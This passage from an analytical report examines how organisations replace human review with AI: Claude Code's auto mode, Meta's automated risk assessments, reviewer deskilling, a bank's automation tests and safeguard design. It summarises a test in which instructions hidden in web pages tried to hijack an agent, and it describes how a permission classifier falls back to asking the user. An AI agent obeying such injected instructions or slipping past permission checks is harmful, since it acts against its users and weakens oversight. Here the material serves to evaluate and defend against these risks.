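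One part of the August evidence may carry over. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and other content could hijack the agent, including when it was using a browser. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against the latest models was only 0.09% even without permission checks, so the resistance came mostly from the models rather than the checks. The test also didn't cover mistakes that involve no attacker, such as an assistant misunderstanding whom its user wanted to write to.

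Some experienced users of auto mode already make an exception for messages. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineering manager at Garner Health who configures auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. It also describes an engineer at Nuro who checks each code review before it goes to a colleague. Their caution is informative because they recommend the product. Sending messages may be a much larger part of the work in Claude's other apps than in Claude Code.

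A default also reaches people who never considered the question. Vonk (2026) chose auto mode in June, knowing what it did, and points out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default applies to everyone else as well.

The August default for coding is therefore well supported, but the October extension needs its own test. Anthropic could repeat the experiment with ordinary users of the other apps, planting misaddressed emails, deleted appointments and overwritten documents instead of dangerous commands. If people miss nearly all of these errors and the classifier doesn't, the extension is justified too.

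### Meta's product risk reviews

Meta conducts fewer product reviews than it makes moderation decisions, but each review can affect billions of people. Citing internal documents, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* that the company would automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, staff had to approve new features and updates before launch. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team then verifies that it has met the requirements. People review a project if it involves new risks or the team asks them to.

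The plan covered changes to Meta's algorithms, safety features and rules for sharing content. The documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and "integrity", which includes violent content and falsehoods. Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that experts still handled novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. Decisions about products and data in the EU would stay with its Irish headquarters.

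Both accounts could be true, because moving a button in a teenager's account settings is a low-risk decision in a sensitive area. The weak point is sorting projects by risk, because the automated decision depends on how a project is described, and someone who wants to launch quickly has a reason to describe it as ordinary. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how quickly they launch.

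Meta has since widened the process to cover more kinds of risk and relied more on automation, according to IAPP's *Meta's risk evolution* (June 2025). In October 2025, the company cut roles from its risk organisation. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the number above 100, while Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, describes it as unspecified. In Meta's own account of the programme, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026), Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes that the goal is to make manual processes "the fallback — not the default", and that in most cases AI does a first pass while experts double-check for accuracy. If experts do check most cases, Meta hasn't removed human review from them, but Protti doesn't say how many they check or how often they disagree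 with the AI.

The volume of reviews has probably grown as well. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* for 2024 reports an average of 1,400 privacy reviews a month. Meta's newer *Privacy progress update* page reports 1,800 risk reviews a month, though these cover a broader range of risks. If Meta automated 90% of those 1,800 reviews, people would assess about 180 a month.

That newer page also describes a way the automated share can keep growing. When existing requirements don't cover a product, senior experts make the critical decisions, and Meta turns those decisions into requirements. This is sensible because it saves experts from answering the same question repeatedly. But similar products then no longer count as new, so someone has to notice if one differs in a way that matters. The most useful evidence would be the share of automated decisions that auditors overturn, reported separately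 for youth risk, AI safety and integrity.

### How reviewers lose their skills

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. An agent produces more text than anyone can follow, and its user has their own task to finish, so approving becomes a habit. The agent also does the work that used to keep the user in practice, which makes the user worse at recognising a bad result. If the developer then trains the next model on those approvals, the training may reward plans that are easy to skim rather than plans that are right.

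The paper contains no new experiment, and some of the research it relies on is preliminary, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. In a more relevant study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies that experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using AI to help find growths that can become cancerous. The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, but it is what one would expect if the doctors had lost some skill.

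The supply of future reviewers is also at risk. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers about how AI was changing their work, and one senior engineer, quoted by Deseret News (2025), said that junior colleagues asked questions less often, but acknowledged that AI answers them faster. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners and proposed, as a hypothesis for others to test, that an organisation should give AI only as much authority as its oversight and its workforce's skills can support.

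Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors in the agent's output and giving overseers who miss them a break, another task or retraining. They also want people to practise regularly without AI, and organisations to choose overseers who don't benefit from approving the output. Another warning sign is review time that falls while the approval rate stays the same. They admit that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use it in performance reviews, which would give reviewers a reason to look busy.

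Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that an agent takes actions, whereas a search engine returns results for a person to judge. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that a person should supervise every action.

### A bank's test for when not to automate

Before automating a job, a company could assess how much skill and backup it would lose. In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), who work at an AI lab of the bank Santander, propose five tests that a role must pass in sequence. Automation must first bring a net benefit of at least 15%. The role then gets a score from 0 to 1 for each of four risks: losing unwritten knowledge, losing resilience when systems fail, the cost of complying with future regulation, and losing public trust. Each score must be below 0.70,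 and their weighted average below 0.60.

In one invented example, invoice entry passes every test, but deciding how to respond to failures in live systems does not pass the resilience test, scoring 0.82. It fails because nobody could take over by hand, the company can tolerate only an hour's interruption, and five other automated systems depend on the role.

The order of the tests is sensible, since savings alone aren't enough for a role to be automated. The scoring is less convincing. Having no manual backup adds only about 0.10 to the resilience score under the paper's formulas, and the form includes a question about whether a backup exists but not about whether anyone has tried it. The formulas also give a role a lower risk score if the person in it spots new kinds of threat, which seems backwards because that is a reason to keep the person.

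The paper defines "automation debt" as the share of a process's working time that the company has automated, and a share of 80% or more triggers a warning. This addresses a problem that is easy to miss when a company decides on each step separately. A bank might automate all five steps of issuing a loan, each for a good reason, and find that nobody can issue a loan by hand. But the warning doesn't apply if the law requires human involvement in even one step. A reviewer who approves everything would meet that condition, even if they couldn't keep the process running when the automation failed.

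For now, the questions that Rodríguez Arias and colleagues ask are more useful than their scores. The researchers acknowledge that their lab's experts chose the weights and thresholds, that a study testing these against real decisions has no results yet, and that a company could adjust the settings to justify cuts it already wanted.

### Companies that reversed course

Automation doesn't always expand, and some companies have scaled it back. YouTube gave moderation work back to people within months in 2020, and Apple suspended its news summaries. Zillow, a US property website, used an algorithm to help set the prices it paid for homes. In November 2021 it announced that it would close its home-buying business, after writing down the value of its homes by about $304 million in one quarter. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer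 service agents. In 2025 its chief executive said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again.

Operators seem to withdraw a bad system sooner when its errors hurt them, though these are only the famous cases. Zillow lost its own money, Klarna risked losing customers, and Apple faced complaints from a broadcaster with a large audience. The people who paid for Robodebt's errors had much less influence, and the government kept averaging incomes for four years.

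An organisation can also withdraw automation more easily if it still has reviewers, as YouTube did. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied a company that stopped using software for managing its fixed assets and found that staff had lost skills while relying on it. The staff recovered, but a company usually discovers such a loss when it needs the skills.

### Safeguards and how they fail

The simplest safeguard is a written list of the decisions that a system may make alone. It works best when the software enforces it. If a forum's comment filter has no permission to suspend members, staff can't accidentally start using it for suspensions. Anthropic similarly designs auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. A vague entry such as "harmful comments" sets no real limit, because staff can fit almost anything into it. The list should also name who may use the output.

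Limits on value and volume reduce the losses from the errors that remain. Both are needed, because a low limit per item can still permit a large total loss. If a shop's system may refund up to €50 without review and handles 10,000 requests a day, a fault that nobody finds for two weeks could cost the shop €7 million in wrong refunds. People can also split a large request into small ones to stay under the limit per item. The shop should limit the total per customer and per day, and send everything above those limits to staff.

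When approvals expire, someone has to argue for continuing, so stopping doesn't depend on a critic making the case. But renewal can become automatic, especially if the organisation can't manage without the system. If it has 20 reviewers for 200,000 items a day, nobody will let an approval lapse. Renewal should therefore require a fresh audit and a realistic plan for running without the system, which might mean delaying most items or suspending the service.

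Reassessment has to start automatically, because the people who extend a system may not think of that as changing it. Canada's directive requires departments to update their assessments when a system's functionality or scope changes. An operator could add measurable triggers, such as a doubling of volume, a new program reading the output, or too few trained reviewers. Claude Code's auto mode has a small version of this, going back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

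Retained reviewers make the other safeguards possible. In the million-item pipeline, five people each reading 500 items a day would cost about $750 a day, a tiny fraction of the cost of full review. They could do the audits, hear appeals and practise on cases without seeing the system's answer. They couldn't take over the whole pipeline, so the operator has to decide beforehand which items they would handle if the system failed. Managers looking for savings will be tempted to cut these reviewers first, because they find very little in a good year.

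Someone outside the team should have the power to restore human review. At Meta, a board committee of independent directors meets at least quarterly and is briefed on the privacy programme, including an outside assessment of it. This helps with oversight of the whole programme, but about 5,400 reviews may take place between two meetings. The tribunal members who ruled against Robodebt were also independent, but they could only decide the cases in front of them. The person with this power needs direct access to audit results and complaints, and pay that doesn't depend on launches. They could also restore human review for one ordinary day each year to test whether the organisation will obey and whether its reviewers can still do the work.
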